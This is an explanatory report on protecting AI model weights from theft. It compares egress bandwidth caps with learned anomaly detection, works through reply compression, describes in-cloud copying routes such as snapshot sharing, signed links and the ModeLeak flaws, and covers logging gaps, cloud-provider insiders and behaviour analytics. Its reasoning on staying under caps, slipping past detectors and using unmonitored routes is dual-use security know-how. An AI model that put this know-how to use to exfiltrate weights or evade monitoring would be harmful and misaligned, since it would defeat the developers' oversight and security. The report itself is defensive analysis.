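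Images, audio and video are a bigger gap in the defenses against weight theft. The published tests cover only text, and these formats take up far more bytes, which leaves more room for hidden data. A developer whose models produce video would have to extend exact replay to video or limit how much video each server can send.

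## Fixed limits on outgoing bandwidth compared with learned detection

An egress cap is a fixed upper limit on how much data can leave a server per unit of time. Network equipment enforces the cap regardless of what the data look like. If the weights take up S bytes and the cap is C bytes a day, copying them over the capped link takes at least S/C days. At 100 gigabytes a day, a 1-terabyte file takes at least ten days. Encrypting the weights or hiding them in replies doesn't shorten that time, because the data still count toward the cap. To copy the weights faster, a thief would have to shrink the file, get the cap raised or find another way out.

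Unlike an anomaly detector, a bandwidth cap doesn't need a model of normal traffic. New kinds of harmless traffic don't make it less reliable, a patient thief can't gradually retrain it, and its guarantee doesn't depend on how often thieves attack. A cap burdens customers instead of analysts, since customers have to wait whenever legitimate traffic reaches the limit. It also provides no evidence of theft. A thief who stays under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day can eventually take a terabyte of weights without the cap revealing it. A detector might reveal the theft on the first day, or it might never raise an alarm.

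A bandwidth cap sets a minimum time for stealing weights only over the link it limits. It doesn't protect a backup on another network, or weights that a thief copies between cloud accounts without crossing that link.

### Greenblatt's proposal

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued for a strict limit on the total data that inference servers send out, ideally keeping the total over the model's working life below the model's size. Under that limit, even an intruder who controlled every server couldn't send out a full copy.

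A fixed limit on outgoing data works only if customers need less data than the weights contain. Greenblatt estimated how much they would need from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which imply that training is most efficient with about 20 tokens of text per weight. If users ran far more tokens through the finished model than it was trained on, the developer would probably have done better to train a stronger model. Greenblatt therefore expected the model to process at most 100 times as many tokens for users as it had in training, and thought the number might be notably lower. Most of these tokens would be prompts, which don't have to leave the data centre.

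The rest of the argument depends on compressing the text. Suppose a model writes 20 tokens per weight for its users, as many as it processed in training. At 0.1 bits per token, Greenblatt's optimistic figure, the compressed output is 2 bits per weight, a quarter of the size of a file that stores each weight in one byte. If the model writes ten times as many tokens, the compressed output is 2.5 times the size of the file, and a cap that allows this much output can delay the theft but can't rule it out.

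Greenblatt also made an estimate for GPT-6, then a future model, assuming its weights would take up 100 terabytes. If the model wrote a 100,000-token book for every person on Earth, the 800 trillion tokens would compress to 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. The 100-terabyte assumption may have been too high, since Anthropic's "multi-terabyte" weights appear to be far smaller. The same compressed books would be twice the size of a 5-terabyte model.

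To reduce the output further, Greenblatt suggested keeping intermediate reasoning and rejected drafts inside the data centre. Researchers who use the model heavily could work on servers next door, with a separate limit on the data leaving those servers. The outgoing cable should be physically unable to carry data faster than a set rate, and several independently built devices should count the data it carries. Intruders would then have to try physical methods, such as smuggling out a disk.

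Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that the proposal could fairly cheaply force attackers into such physical methods, and about 60 per cent that compressing and limiting output would be a useful defence, though without strong guarantees. These are personal estimates. Greenblatt disclaimed expertise in security and noted that the answer depends heavily on figures that only AI companies have.

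### What Anthropic has adopted

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the most detailed early account of such limits in use, describing "preliminary" egress controls on the systems that hold the company's weights. Anthropic had introduced more than 100 new security controls and considered this one more experimental than the others it described. It hoped eventually to make the limits so low that even an attacker who had compromised much of the company would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. It also thought it might one day have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

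In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic said that its systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. The control therefore combines a limit with a detector, and its protection depends partly on the detector working. The company said that introducing the limits had forced it to work out how data leave its systems, and that this had improved its detection and response.

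Anthropic described the limits more cautiously in 2026, writing in February only that they make large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable". Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview, repeats that description and adds that staff occasionally gave the model relatively sensitive internal access, which increased the risk of exposing sensitive data. The update also describes automatic tests that check whether machines that shouldn't be able to exchange traffic can do so. Similar tests would be useful for a bandwidth cap, because a configuration error could remove it without anyone noticing. Neither the 2025 account nor these two 2026 documents give the permitted rate, so outsiders can't calculate the minimum time for a theft.

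Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarises the report's appendix on weight security. The appendix again listed egress limits among ten controls, but Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so the public can't tell whether any of the caveats concern the egress limits.

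According to the same commentary, Anthropic expected weight theft to become harder to prevent because new computing capacity was coming from providers with uneven security and attackers were improving faster than defenders. Closing off other ways to copy a model's abilities, such as distillation, also makes stealing the weights more attractive. A developer that relies on bandwidth caps has to find and limit another set of outgoing links each time it adds a provider.

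### A draft standard with no customers

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much stricter version. It is a non-binding draft written for a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029.

Control SC-7(10), in a catalogue published by the US standards agency NIST, covers preventing exfiltration. NIST lists many ways to do this, including analysing traffic for departures from the expected volume and type. Thiergart and colleagues keep such monitoring as an extra layer but rely mainly on hardware that limits how much data can leave each weight enclave. The limit is meant to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". They don't specify a limit because each developer would set its own, based on the size of its models and how long it wants a theft to take.

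These rules would require each enclave to fit in one facility and staff to carry any transfer above the limit on encrypted physical media. Training one model across distant sites might become infeasible, because the sites constantly exchange large updates. Thiergart and colleagues do not solve this problem, but mention carrying the updates on disks once a day as one speculative solution.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft avoids the difficulty of serving customers by prohibiting external network connections. It is mainly for a company whose best models do AI research internally, where the necessary output from an enclave might be as small as an experiment plan. They acknowledge that the bandwidth cap works only if the weights are much larger than that output, and that a developer would otherwise need different controls. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief and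 a former chief from Google DeepMind contributed to the draft. The acknowledgements state that contributing doesn't imply endorsing everything in it, so the names aren't evidence that those companies have adopted it.

### Making replies smaller

A commercial service has to set its cap at least as high as its customers' traffic. Suppose a developer has a 1-terabyte model and sends out 1 terabyte of text a day, counted at about two bytes per token. The lowest workable cap is 1 terabyte a day, so a thief needs at least one day to send out the weights. If the developer compresses the text tenfold, it can lower the cap to 100 gigabytes a day, and the minimum rises to ten days. But if the thief also compresses the weights 16-fold, they can send out the resulting 62.5 gigabytes in 15 hours.

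Greenblatt proposed compressing the text by running the same small model, one whose theft wouldn't matter much, inside and outside the protected data centre. The small model inside estimates the probability of each token in a reply, and a method called arithmetic coding uses about −log₂ p bits to send a token with probability p. A token with a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, while one with a probability of 0.001 takes about 10. The outside computer makes the same predictions and uses them to recover the text. In a small experiment for Greenblatt's post, Fabien Roger compressed replies to less than 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 bits looked unlikely without further measures.

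Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. Using an open model, Mistral-7B, they compressed replies from real chatbot conversations to 18 per cent of their original size. Adding small adapters, each trained on one subject such as computer code, reduced this to 9 per cent, or 10 per cent when software chose the adapter from the prompt alone. One passage in the paper gives about 3 per cent for the adapters, but the detailed results show 9. At 9 per cent, a token takes about 1.4 bits, which is 14 times Greenblatt's optimistic figure. Greenblatt's books for everyone on Earth would then fill about 140 terabytes instead of 10.

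Customers may not need the exact words the model first wrote. When researchers asked the model to rewrite its answers to mathematics problems as succinctly as possible and then compressed them, the size fell to between 3.4 and 3.9 per cent of the original. Choosing the most compressible of several answers changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. They didn't measure whether shorter answers were less clear or taught the reader less.

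One extreme way to reduce outgoing data is based on the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. The larger Claude Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its work. The protected side can run its own copy of Haiku to work out the questions, so only Opus's ten answers, at one bit each, have to be sent out.

The table shows how each method would affect the example service if it worked on every reply and the cap exactly matched the compressed traffic.

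| Method | Share of original size | Minimum time to copy 1 TB | Minimum time to copy 62.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| Mistral-7B alone | 18% | 5.6 days | 8 hours |
| Adapter chosen from the prompt | 10% | 10 days | 15 hours |
| Succinct rewrite, then compression | 3.4–3.9% | 26–29 days | 1.6–1.8 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06–0.37% | 270–1,670 days | 17–104 days |

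The method in the last row is far from a working service. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku couldn't, Opus's ten answers led Haiku to a correct solution 23 to 72 per cent of the time on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. The 72 per cent comes from only 12 problems. Much of the improvement happened without Opus. On a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku fixed 19 per cent when it answered its own questions and 23 per cent when Opus answered them. On competition mathematics, it fixed 11 per cent alone and 7 per cent with Opus's answers. Opus also had the correct solutions to refer to, which it wouldn't have with a real customer's question.

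When the method failed, Haiku often checked every step of a wrong approach or was too confused to ask anything useful. Asking 100 questions instead of ten barely helped. Rinberg and colleagues tested only problems with answers they could check, so we don't know how the method would do on advice or creative writing. A real service would need a fallback for the failures, which would determine the cap. If a fifth of replies needed ordinary tenfold compression, replies would average at least 2 per cent of their original size, and stealing 1 terabyte would take at least about 50 days.

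The rounding differences that make replies hard to verify also interfere with arithmetic coding, which requires the two copies of the small model to produce identical probabilities. One mismatch can garble everything after it. Restarting the code at intervals confines the damage to one block, but the researchers don't consider the problem solved. They also warn that people with access to a model could use the same methods to extract more proprietary information per bit.

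### Why the cap has to rise

A per-second cap on outgoing data has to allow for peak demand, which might be three times the average at midday, so it leaves a thief plenty of spare capacity at night. The developer can also set a daily quota, which allows fast transfers at midday but limits the day's total to, say, 1.2 terabytes.

As traffic grows, the bandwidth cap has to rise, which shortens the minimum time needed to steal the weights. If traffic grows by 10 per cent a month, it doubles in just over seven months, and the minimum time halves. Spreading the service over ten sites helps, because each site holds a full copy of the weights but needs only a tenth of the total cap. A thief who controls one site then needs ten times as long to copy them. However, the developer has to defend ten sites, and a thief who controls all of them can steal the weights as quickly as before.

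Serving images also requires a higher cap. A one-megabyte image is as large as 500,000 tokens at two bytes each, so a million such images a day would double the traffic of the example service. The compression tests didn't cover images. A developer could give a separate image model its own cap, but that wouldn't work for a single model that produces both text and images.

A bandwidth limit also slows the developer's own transfers of its weights. At 100 gigabytes a day, sending a new 1-terabyte version to 20 sites one after another would take 200 days. Carrying the weights on encrypted disks avoids the limit but is slow and requires guards. Exempting approved transfers is easier, but it gives an intruder an uncapped route to look for. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls among its next steps.

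Smaller models are harder to protect with a cap. They have fewer weights to steal, and they often generate many more tokens because they are cheap to run. Greenblatt acknowledged that the proposal might work much less well for them. Under a cap of 1 terabyte a day, a thief could copy out a 100-gigabyte model in 2.4 hours. A thief who already has an earlier version of a model may need to copy only the differences.

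### Whether anyone would notice a full link

The minimum time S/C assumes that the thief uses the whole link. Customers would then receive no replies, and someone would surely notice if every request to a large service failed for a day. A thief who wants to stay hidden has to leave room for customer traffic. If that traffic averages L bytes a day, copying the weights with the remaining capacity takes S/(C − L) days.

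With a daily quota of 1.2 terabytes and 1 terabyte of ordinary traffic, a thief who avoids disrupting the service can use only the spare 200 gigabytes a day. Stealing 1 terabyte then takes five days, compared with 20 hours using the whole quota. If the developer compresses the replies tenfold and lowers the quota to 120 gigabytes, the same theft takes 50 days, and stealing a 62.5-gigabyte file takes about three days. Against such a thief, the spare capacity therefore matters more than the quota itself. A developer can reduce the spare capacity by setting the quota closer to normal demand, but will then turn customers away more often when demand jumps.

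A thief could also take over capacity that customers are using. Greenblatt thought it would be hard to take much this way, because the thief would have to generate a huge amount of fake traffic or alter real replies, and users would notice a drop in quality. Compression may weaken this argument. The decoder outside the data centre turns any string of bits, including encrypted weights, into text that is likely under the small model. In principle, customers would get fluent answers of roughly the small model's quality instead of errors or gibberish. Rerunning a sample of replies on a trusted server should expose the substitution.

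Engineers who notice a full link might mistake a theft for a surge in demand or a fault, and spend hours trying to restore service while the copying continues. That mistake would be serious if the thief needs only 15 hours, but less so if the minimum is ten days. At a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, an automatic cut-off after the link has been full for an hour would limit the loss to about 4 gigabytes, but it would also shut out customers during a genuine surge.

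### Using a cap and a detector together

A detector that examines daily totals cannot stop a thief who copies everything between two checks. A quota can limit the thief to, for example, 120 gigabytes between checks, however badly the detector performs. This slows the theft, which gives a cumulative-sum test time to gather evidence.

The detector then has to catch thefts that stay well below the cap. Suppose the compressed traffic varies by 10 gigabytes a day in ways the developer can't explain, and the thief takes 5 gigabytes a day. By the formulas given earlier, a cumulative-sum test that raises one false alarm every 1,000 days would need 31 days on average to detect the theft. By then the thief would have copied only 155 gigabytes of a 1-terabyte file, but would have finished copying a 62.5-gigabyte file after 12.5 days. Lowering the cap wouldn't help unless it left less than 5 gigabytes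 a day to spare.

Compressing the replies helps the detector as well as the cap. It shrinks ordinary traffic, and probably the variation in it, but can't shrink weights that the thief has already compressed and encrypted, so a theft of the same size stands out more.

A cap also makes some alarms possible without machine learning. If the developer sets the cap well above the normal peak, a link that stays near the limit has few innocent explanations. Changes to the cap's settings and transfers exempted from it should be rare enough for someone to check each one. A learned detector can look for preparations for theft that a cap can't reveal, such as an unfamiliar account reading the weights or a program compressing them.

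Each control can also limit the damage when the other fails. The cap still slows a thief who has trained the detector to classify the theft as normal, and the detector may flag a transfer over a link that engineers forgot to cap. This works only if different administrators run the two on separate equipment. Otherwise an intruder with one stolen login could raise the cap and turn off the detector.

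## Copies made inside a cloud that never cross the monitored link

A copy made inside a cloud may never cross the link that a bandwidth cap limits. A developer that rents storage from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can copy its files by sending the provider a short request, which the provider carries out on its own machines and network. An intruder who gains permission to make such requests can copy the weights into their own account without any of the data passing through the developer's servers.

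The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of intruders' methods. Its entry *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019) warns that a defender who monitors large transfers out of a cloud may overlook transfers to another account within it. These transfers can also blend in with legitimate traffic because they use the provider's normal interfaces and internal addresses.

### Four kinds of copy

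Customers manage cloud storage through API calls, which are requests from a program or an administrator to the provider. A call specifies a file, disk or model and what to do with it, but it doesn't have to contain any of the data, so a request to share 2 terabytes is no longer than a request to share 2 megabytes.

The first kind of copy uses a snapshot, which is a saved image of a virtual disk. Companies make snapshots as backups and often share them between their own accounts. If an intruder shares one with an outside account, whoever controls that account can make a copy that remains even if the company later withdraws permission.

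Cloud storage keeps files in containers called buckets. Replication automatically copies new files from one bucket to another, usually so that a fault at one site can't destroy everything. If the second bucket belongs to a thief, the thief will receive each new checkpoint without further effort. On Amazon's service, copying files that were already in the first bucket requires a separate request.

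An intruder can also leave the files where they are and grant an outside account permission to read them. Or the intruder can create a signed link, which lets anyone who has it download the files until the link expires.

The last kind involves managed AI services, which store, adjust and run models for customers. Many can export a finished model to a storage bucket. The services' own programs must read model files to run them, so an intruder who takes over one of those programs may be able to copy a model without using the export function.

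### Which logs record the copying

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each offer two main kinds of log. The management log records changes to settings and permissions, and it is on by default. Amazon and Microsoft keep it for 90 days unless the customer stores it for longer, and Google keeps it for 400 days. The data log records each read or write of a file. For ordinary file storage, all three leave it off until the customer turns it on. A busy store can generate a very large number of entries, and keeping them costs money.

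| Kind of copy | What the management log records (on by default) | What only the data log records (off by default) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a snapshot | The change in who may use it | Usually nothing further that matters |
| Replicating a bucket | The new replication setting | The copying of each file |
| Granting an outside account access | The change in permissions | Each file the outsider reads |
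| Signed link | Sometimes only a request for the key that signs links | Each use of the link |
| Export from a managed AI service | Depends on the service | Reads of the underlying model files |

For the first three, a developer that never changed its settings would still have a record of the crucial step. Signed links are harder to detect. MITRE recommends monitoring for their creation, but on Microsoft's cloud anyone who holds a storage account's key can create one on their own computer, so the provider has nothing to log until someone uses the link.

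Splunk's *Aws Snapshot Exfil* shows that stealing a snapshot within a cloud can leave a record in the provider's logs. In July 2021, Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, simulated such a theft on Amazon's cloud and collected the traces from CloudTrail, Amazon's log of API calls. Engineers can use the data to check that a detection rule works, but a single simulation can't show how many false alarms the rule would raise in a company that shares snapshots every day.

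A missing log can also go unnoticed for a long time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a setting at Anthropic turned off the filters against biological misuse on traffic from its feedback vendors, along with the record of what the filters would have flagged, from May 2025 to April 2026. This affected about 133 million exchanges. The incident did not involve weight theft, but a developer could similarly find out after a theft that nobody had turned on the data log for one of its checkpoint stores.

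### Why the size of the file hardly matters

Stealing a larger file over the network takes more traffic per day or more days, and either gives a detector more evidence. When a single API call shares a whole snapshot, the detector may have only one log entry to examine.

A copy made inside a cloud can take a single call, which gives a detector only one chance to catch it. A detector with an independent 10 per cent chance of catching each event would catch 96 per cent of thefts that took 30 days and gave it one chance a day, but only 10 per cent of thefts that took a single call. A cumulative-sum test would not help with a single call either, because it needs a series of events to add up.

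The model's size is slightly more useful for detection if the thief reads the files one at a time. A 2-terabyte model stored in 5-gigabyte pieces takes 400 reads, and the data log would list them all if it were turned on. But an inference server makes the same 400 reads whenever it loads the model, so the detector has to rely mainly on which account is reading and where the data are going.

A stolen copy inside the cloud stays on the provider's disks until the thief downloads it or moves it elsewhere, so the provider could freeze the thief's account if the developer reported the theft in time. The developer wouldn't have that option with a copy on the thief's own server. However, the thief can download the files over a link that the developer doesn't monitor, or rent chips from the same provider and run the model there.

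### ModeLeak

*ModeLeak*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows how an intruder could copy models from inside Vertex AI, Google's managed platform for training and running models. It describes two vulnerabilities, both of which Google has since fixed.

The first was in custom jobs, which are pieces of code that customers run while tuning a model. Each job ran under a service agent, an identity that Google's platform uses to act on the customer's behalf. By default, this agent could read and write every storage bucket in the customer's project and read all the tables in its main database service. The researchers needed only the right to create custom jobs to take over the agent and its access.

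The second started with a poisoned model. In the researchers' scenario, an attacker uploads it to a public repository and a data scientist deploys it without knowing it is poisoned. The researchers deployed such a model in their own test project and gained control of the machine running it. The identity on that machine had only read permission, but they could still list and download the project's other deployed models.

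They also copied adapters, the additional weights produced when a customer tunes a large language model. Google's console had disabled the export button for these models, but the compromised identity could still read the buckets where the adapter files were stored.

Palo Alto Networks demonstrated the theft of customers' tuned models and adapters, a much smaller theft than that of a frontier model's full weights. Even so, this kind of theft is hard for anomaly detection to catch, because service agents routinely read model files and their baseline already includes most of what a thief would do. A graph model might detect that a program serving one model had begun to read all the others, but it would need the data log. Some of the files were in a project that Google managed for the customer, where the customer may not have had access to that log.

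### Known intrusions

The clearest known case of copying within a cloud dates from 2016. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1537 Transfer Data to Cloud Account Mappings* cites a July 2018 US indictment of Russian military intelligence officers, who allegedly made snapshots of the Democratic National Committee's cloud systems and moved them to accounts they had registered with the same provider.

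Recent cases are less clear. According to MITRE, the criminal group Storm-0501 used a Microsoft tool to copy data from a victim's cloud to its own infrastructure, but MITRE doesn't specify whether that infrastructure was in the same cloud. In August 2025 Microsoft described an attack in which the group took over an administrator's account, copied the data, deleted the originals and the backups, and demanded a ransom. The victim was bound to notice the deletions and the ransom demand, but someone stealing weights would have good reason to leave the originals alone.

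The other two groups in MITRE's entry, INC Ransom and RedCurl, sent data to Mega, a file-storage service. Those transfers leave the victim's network, so a detector that monitors uploads might catch them. There is therefore little public evidence that intruders often copy data between accounts of the same provider. Some victims may not know that this happened to them, especially those that never turned on the data log.

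### Refusing the request

A developer can also have the provider refuse these requests. Security engineers call a set of rules that does this a data perimeter. It is meant to let only the developer's own identities reach its data, only from networks the developer expects, and only to move the data to storage the developer owns. Four kinds of control contribute to it.

Organisation-wide policies limit what anyone in the company's cloud accounts can do, including most administrators. One policy might forbid sharing snapshots outside the company, and another might deny outsiders access to any bucket even if someone grants it. An intruder who takes over a single account can't remove these limits. On Amazon's cloud, though, the policies don't restrict the management account that sits above the others, so the company has to guard that account especially well.

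A service perimeter surrounds a group of projects and blocks calls that would carry data across it, even if the caller has valid credentials. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists Google's version, VPC Service Controls, as a defence against this method of theft. The listing is an expert judgement that the control is relevant and doesn't measure how often it works.

Endpoint policies apply at the private connection between a company's machines and the provider's storage. They can limit those machines to buckets the company owns, which stops an intruder on one of the machines from logging in to an outside account and uploading files to it. They don't block a snapshot-sharing request that arrives by another route.

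Encryption keys add a separate barrier, because a copied snapshot is useless to outside accounts that can't use the key that encrypts it. Amazon doesn't allow customers to share snapshots encrypted with its default key. If the customer manages the key, the thief needs access to both the snapshot and the key, and a developer can put different people in charge of each. But any program that loads the weights has to be able to decrypt them, so an intruder who controls that program can make an unencrypted copy.

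Besides the storage rules mentioned earlier, Anthropic rejects operations on sensitive resources if the request comes from outside approved networks, so a stolen login is useless on an attacker's own computer. An intruder working from inside an approved network would pass that check. The storage rules, as Anthropic describes them, apply to writing weights. Sharing a snapshot or granting an outsider access gives someone else permission to read the weights, so a developer needs a separate rule for those actions.

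### Perimeter rules compared with learned detection

Nobody appears to have published detection and false alarm rates for a learned detector tested on this kind of copying in a working company. An invented example shows how the two approaches differ.

Suppose a developer's clouds log 50 million API calls a day, and only 40 of them change the permissions, sharing or replication of storage that holds weights. A detector that scores every call and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 would raise 500 false alarms a day. A detector that scores only those 40 would raise one false alarm every two and a half days, even if it wrongly flagged 1 in 100. In a year with a single theft, each of its alarms would still have less than a 1 per cent chance of being real, but an analyst could check most of them by looking up who owns the receiving account.

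Software can automatically compare the receiving account with a list of accounts the company owns and block the request if there is no match. The rule needs no baseline and works on the first attempt, which matters because a thief may make only one. Engineers can test it by trying to share a worthless file from every account and confirming that each attempt fails. Somebody has to update the list when the company opens a new account or starts work with a new partner, or the rule will block legitimate requests. Each exception also gives a thief another possible destination.

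Learned detection is more useful for activity that the rules permit. A thief might copy the weights to a neglected company test account and send them out from there. An engineer's account might start reading checkpoints from projects it has never accessed. A detector can also look for preparations, such as an identity listing every bucket it can reach, as the researchers did in Vertex AI. Most of these signs will have innocent explanations.

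The rules also help the detector. If no legitimate request shares weights outside the company, a refused attempt to do so is strong evidence of an intruder or a serious mistake. The developer gets that alarm before it loses any data.

### The provider's own staff

These logs and rules apply to requests made through the provider's interface. The provider's employees maintain the underlying storage systems and servers, and the customer's logs don't necessarily record what they do there. Google and Microsoft let some customers see records of staff access to their data or approve that access, but customers have to trust the provider to run these controls honestly.

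This limit is central to a dispute about Anthropic's security commitments. Version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards its models needed, took effect on 14 May 2025. It no longer required ASL-3, the stronger set of safeguards then in preparation, to withstand insiders with access to systems that process the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that ASL-3 was in force. A critic accused the company of quietly weakening the standard at the last minute so that it could meet it, but Anthropic considered the change minor.

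Late in 2025 another critic argued that Anthropic was probably breaking even the revised policy, because it had promised protection it couldn't deliver against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's models were running in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The critic argued that an espionage team at one of those companies, with a senior executive's backing, could get physical access to a server and read the weights from its memory. The critic thought this unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three would consider it worth attempting within a year at about 6 per cent.

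Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that ASL-3 protections covered all the company's deployments, including those in clouds, and that it had made no exceptions. The officer gave no details because they couldn't discuss particular partnerships. The critic then asked whether the weights would be safe even if a provider's executives supported the theft. The officer pointed to the May 2025 change that had excluded sophisticated insiders.

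That answer makes sense only if "insiders" can include people who work for another company. A second Anthropic employee at first agreed that the scenario was outside the policy, but later explained that they had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorised to access the weights. They believed that Anthropic was well protected against providers' staff who could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation. The policy itself referred more broadly to access to the systems. The two employees' explanations are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear which of a provider's employees the commitment covered.

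Others defended the providers, arguing in part that Amazon designs its servers so that no employee can log in to a customer's machine, and that an outside security firm had reviewed the design and found no gaps. The critic answered that this wouldn't stop someone who could tamper with the hardware, and that Anthropic's own paper called for protections that ordinary data centres lack. The defenders had good evidence against the idea that any technician could walk up to a server and take the weights, but much less evidence that the design would stop a well-equipped team acting with its employer's support. Nobody in the exchange published details of how Anthropic's deployments were protected, so outsiders can't settle the question.

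The argument resumed after Anthropic released a substantially revised version of the policy on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The critic from late 2025 called the change a broken promise, because employees had presented the earlier commitments as binding, and argued that protection against state-backed hackers had never been achievable on the timetable Anthropic implied. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy acknowledged understanding better than before how hard it is to secure weights against the strongest attackers.

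Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that the industry protect weights against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company stated that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers.

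Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious insiders, according to passages thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The searches could help Anthropic notice an unusual snapshot or permission change by its own staff. They wouldn't reveal a cloud provider's technician reading a server's memory, because that leaves no entry in the logs Anthropic collects.

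Anthropic has to trust a growing number of companies. *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX also owns xAI, a competing AI developer, which continued to use a separate site. There is no public sign that SpaceX or any other host has tried to take Anthropic's weights. If one did, Anthropic would have to rely on hardware design, contract terms and the host's fear of being caught, because its own anomaly detectors would probably have no data to examine.

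## Insiders with valid credentials and behaviour analytics

Employees and intruders with stolen employee logins both have valid credentials, so a developer has to detect theft from what their accounts do. The developer's own logs are more useful against these two groups than against a cloud provider's technicians. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) applies anomaly detection to the actions of accounts, devices and services.

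### How UEBA scores an account

The software gathers logins, badge scans, file reads, permission requests and uploads, and identifies the person or program behind each one. It builds a profile of every account and scores new activity against it, much as the detector in the first worked example did with outgoing traffic. The figures in the rest of this explanation are invented.

Comparing an account with its peers can explain a change that looks alarming on its own. Suppose a researcher who averages 200 gigabytes of checkpoint reads a day, with a standard deviation of 50, reads 400 one day. That is four standard deviations above the researcher's own average. But if colleagues preparing the same release average 380 gigabytes, with a standard deviation of 60, the researcher is only a third of a standard deviation above them, and the software can lower the score.

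UEBA can also score the order of actions. If an account compresses files after 1 in 100 reads of a checkpoint, and contacts a new outside address after 1 in 50 compressions, the chance that both steps follow a given read is about 1 in 5,000. The negative natural logarithm of that chance gives a score of 8.5.

Many insiders never do anything very strange on a single day, so UEBA systems often keep a running risk score that fades with time. One simple rule is

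today's risk = 0.9 × yesterday's risk + today's points

With the alarm threshold set at 25, an account that earns 3 points every day raises an alarm on the 18th day. An account that earns 3 points once a fortnight never gets above 4, so an employee who copies a few documents every other week could continue for years. Raising the daily decay factor from 0.9 to 0.99 would let that employee's score climb to almost 23, which is still below the threshold. But an honest colleague who earns 0.3 points on an average day would then reach 30 and set off a false alarm.

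### Employees, stolen logins and service accounts

A malicious employee uses the right laptop at the usual hours and knows where the files are. The signs are changes in what the employee reads, how much they read, and where they send it, such as an interest in other teams' projects or uploads to personal storage. Someone who steals only files they need for their job may leave no sign except the upload.

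An intruder with a stolen login doesn't know the owner's habits, and may log in from an unfamiliar machine, search for things the owner could find immediately, or try to open systems the owner knows are off limits. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of a former Google employee describes an alert that Google had for mismatched locations. If an account connected from one place while its owner's badge opened a door in another, the system generated an "Impossible Location Signal" and notified the security team. Anthropic lets only approved company devices log in to systems that hold weights. This pushes an intruder towards using the employee's own laptop, which removes the location and device clues but not the unfamiliar behaviour.

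Service accounts, which are used by programs, are the easiest to profile because they do the same few things every day. A person typing commands from one is immediately suspicious. Misuse is harder to detect when the account's normal work already includes reading every model, as with the service account that researchers took over in Google's Vertex AI.

### Tests on invented insiders

Companies rarely publish records of what their staff do, so most research uses synthetic data from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University. The simulated employees in this data log in, send emails, browse the web and copy files, and a few follow scripts for bad behaviour. One searches job sites and then copies data to a thumb drive, another emails files home over three months, and another uploads documents to Dropbox after layoffs.

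The number of insiders varies greatly between versions. Version 4.2 has 70 among 1,000 users, far more than any company would expect. Version 6.2 has five among 4,000 users, over 516 days. A detector that scored each of those 4,000 users daily with a 1 per cent false alarm rate would raise 40 false alarms a day, or more than 20,000 in all.

*Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues, 2017) reported an influential early result on version 6.2 of the CERT insider threat dataset. Its neural networks learned each user's normal behaviour without labelled attacks and showed analysts which features had raised an anomaly score. The best model placed the insiders' activity in the 95.53rd percentile of anomaly scores on average, ahead of the older methods tested. With 4,000 active users, roughly 180 people would still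 rank above a typical insider on a typical day.

Later models score almost perfectly on the CERT data, where *Chimera* (2025) reports an average F1 score of 0.99 for existing methods. The same methods averaged 0.83 on *Chimera*'s own dataset, in which language models play the employees of a technology company, a finance firm and a medical institution and carry out 15 types of insider attack. The drop suggests that the CERT insiders are too easy to recognise. *Chimera*'s employees are also simulated, so neither score shows how well the methods would work at a real company.

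*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known test on a real organisation's staff. It analysed two months of activity by about 5,500 users, to which a separate team had added simulated misconduct by people following scripts. Among the 50 most suspicious user-days, misconduct was up to 65 times as common as in the data overall. If 1 user-day in 1,000 was malicious, about three of those 50 would be malicious at the highest rate, and an analyst could work through a list of that length.

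### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider theft at an AI developer is Linwei Ding's. He took documents about the computers that train and run Google's models, not model weights.

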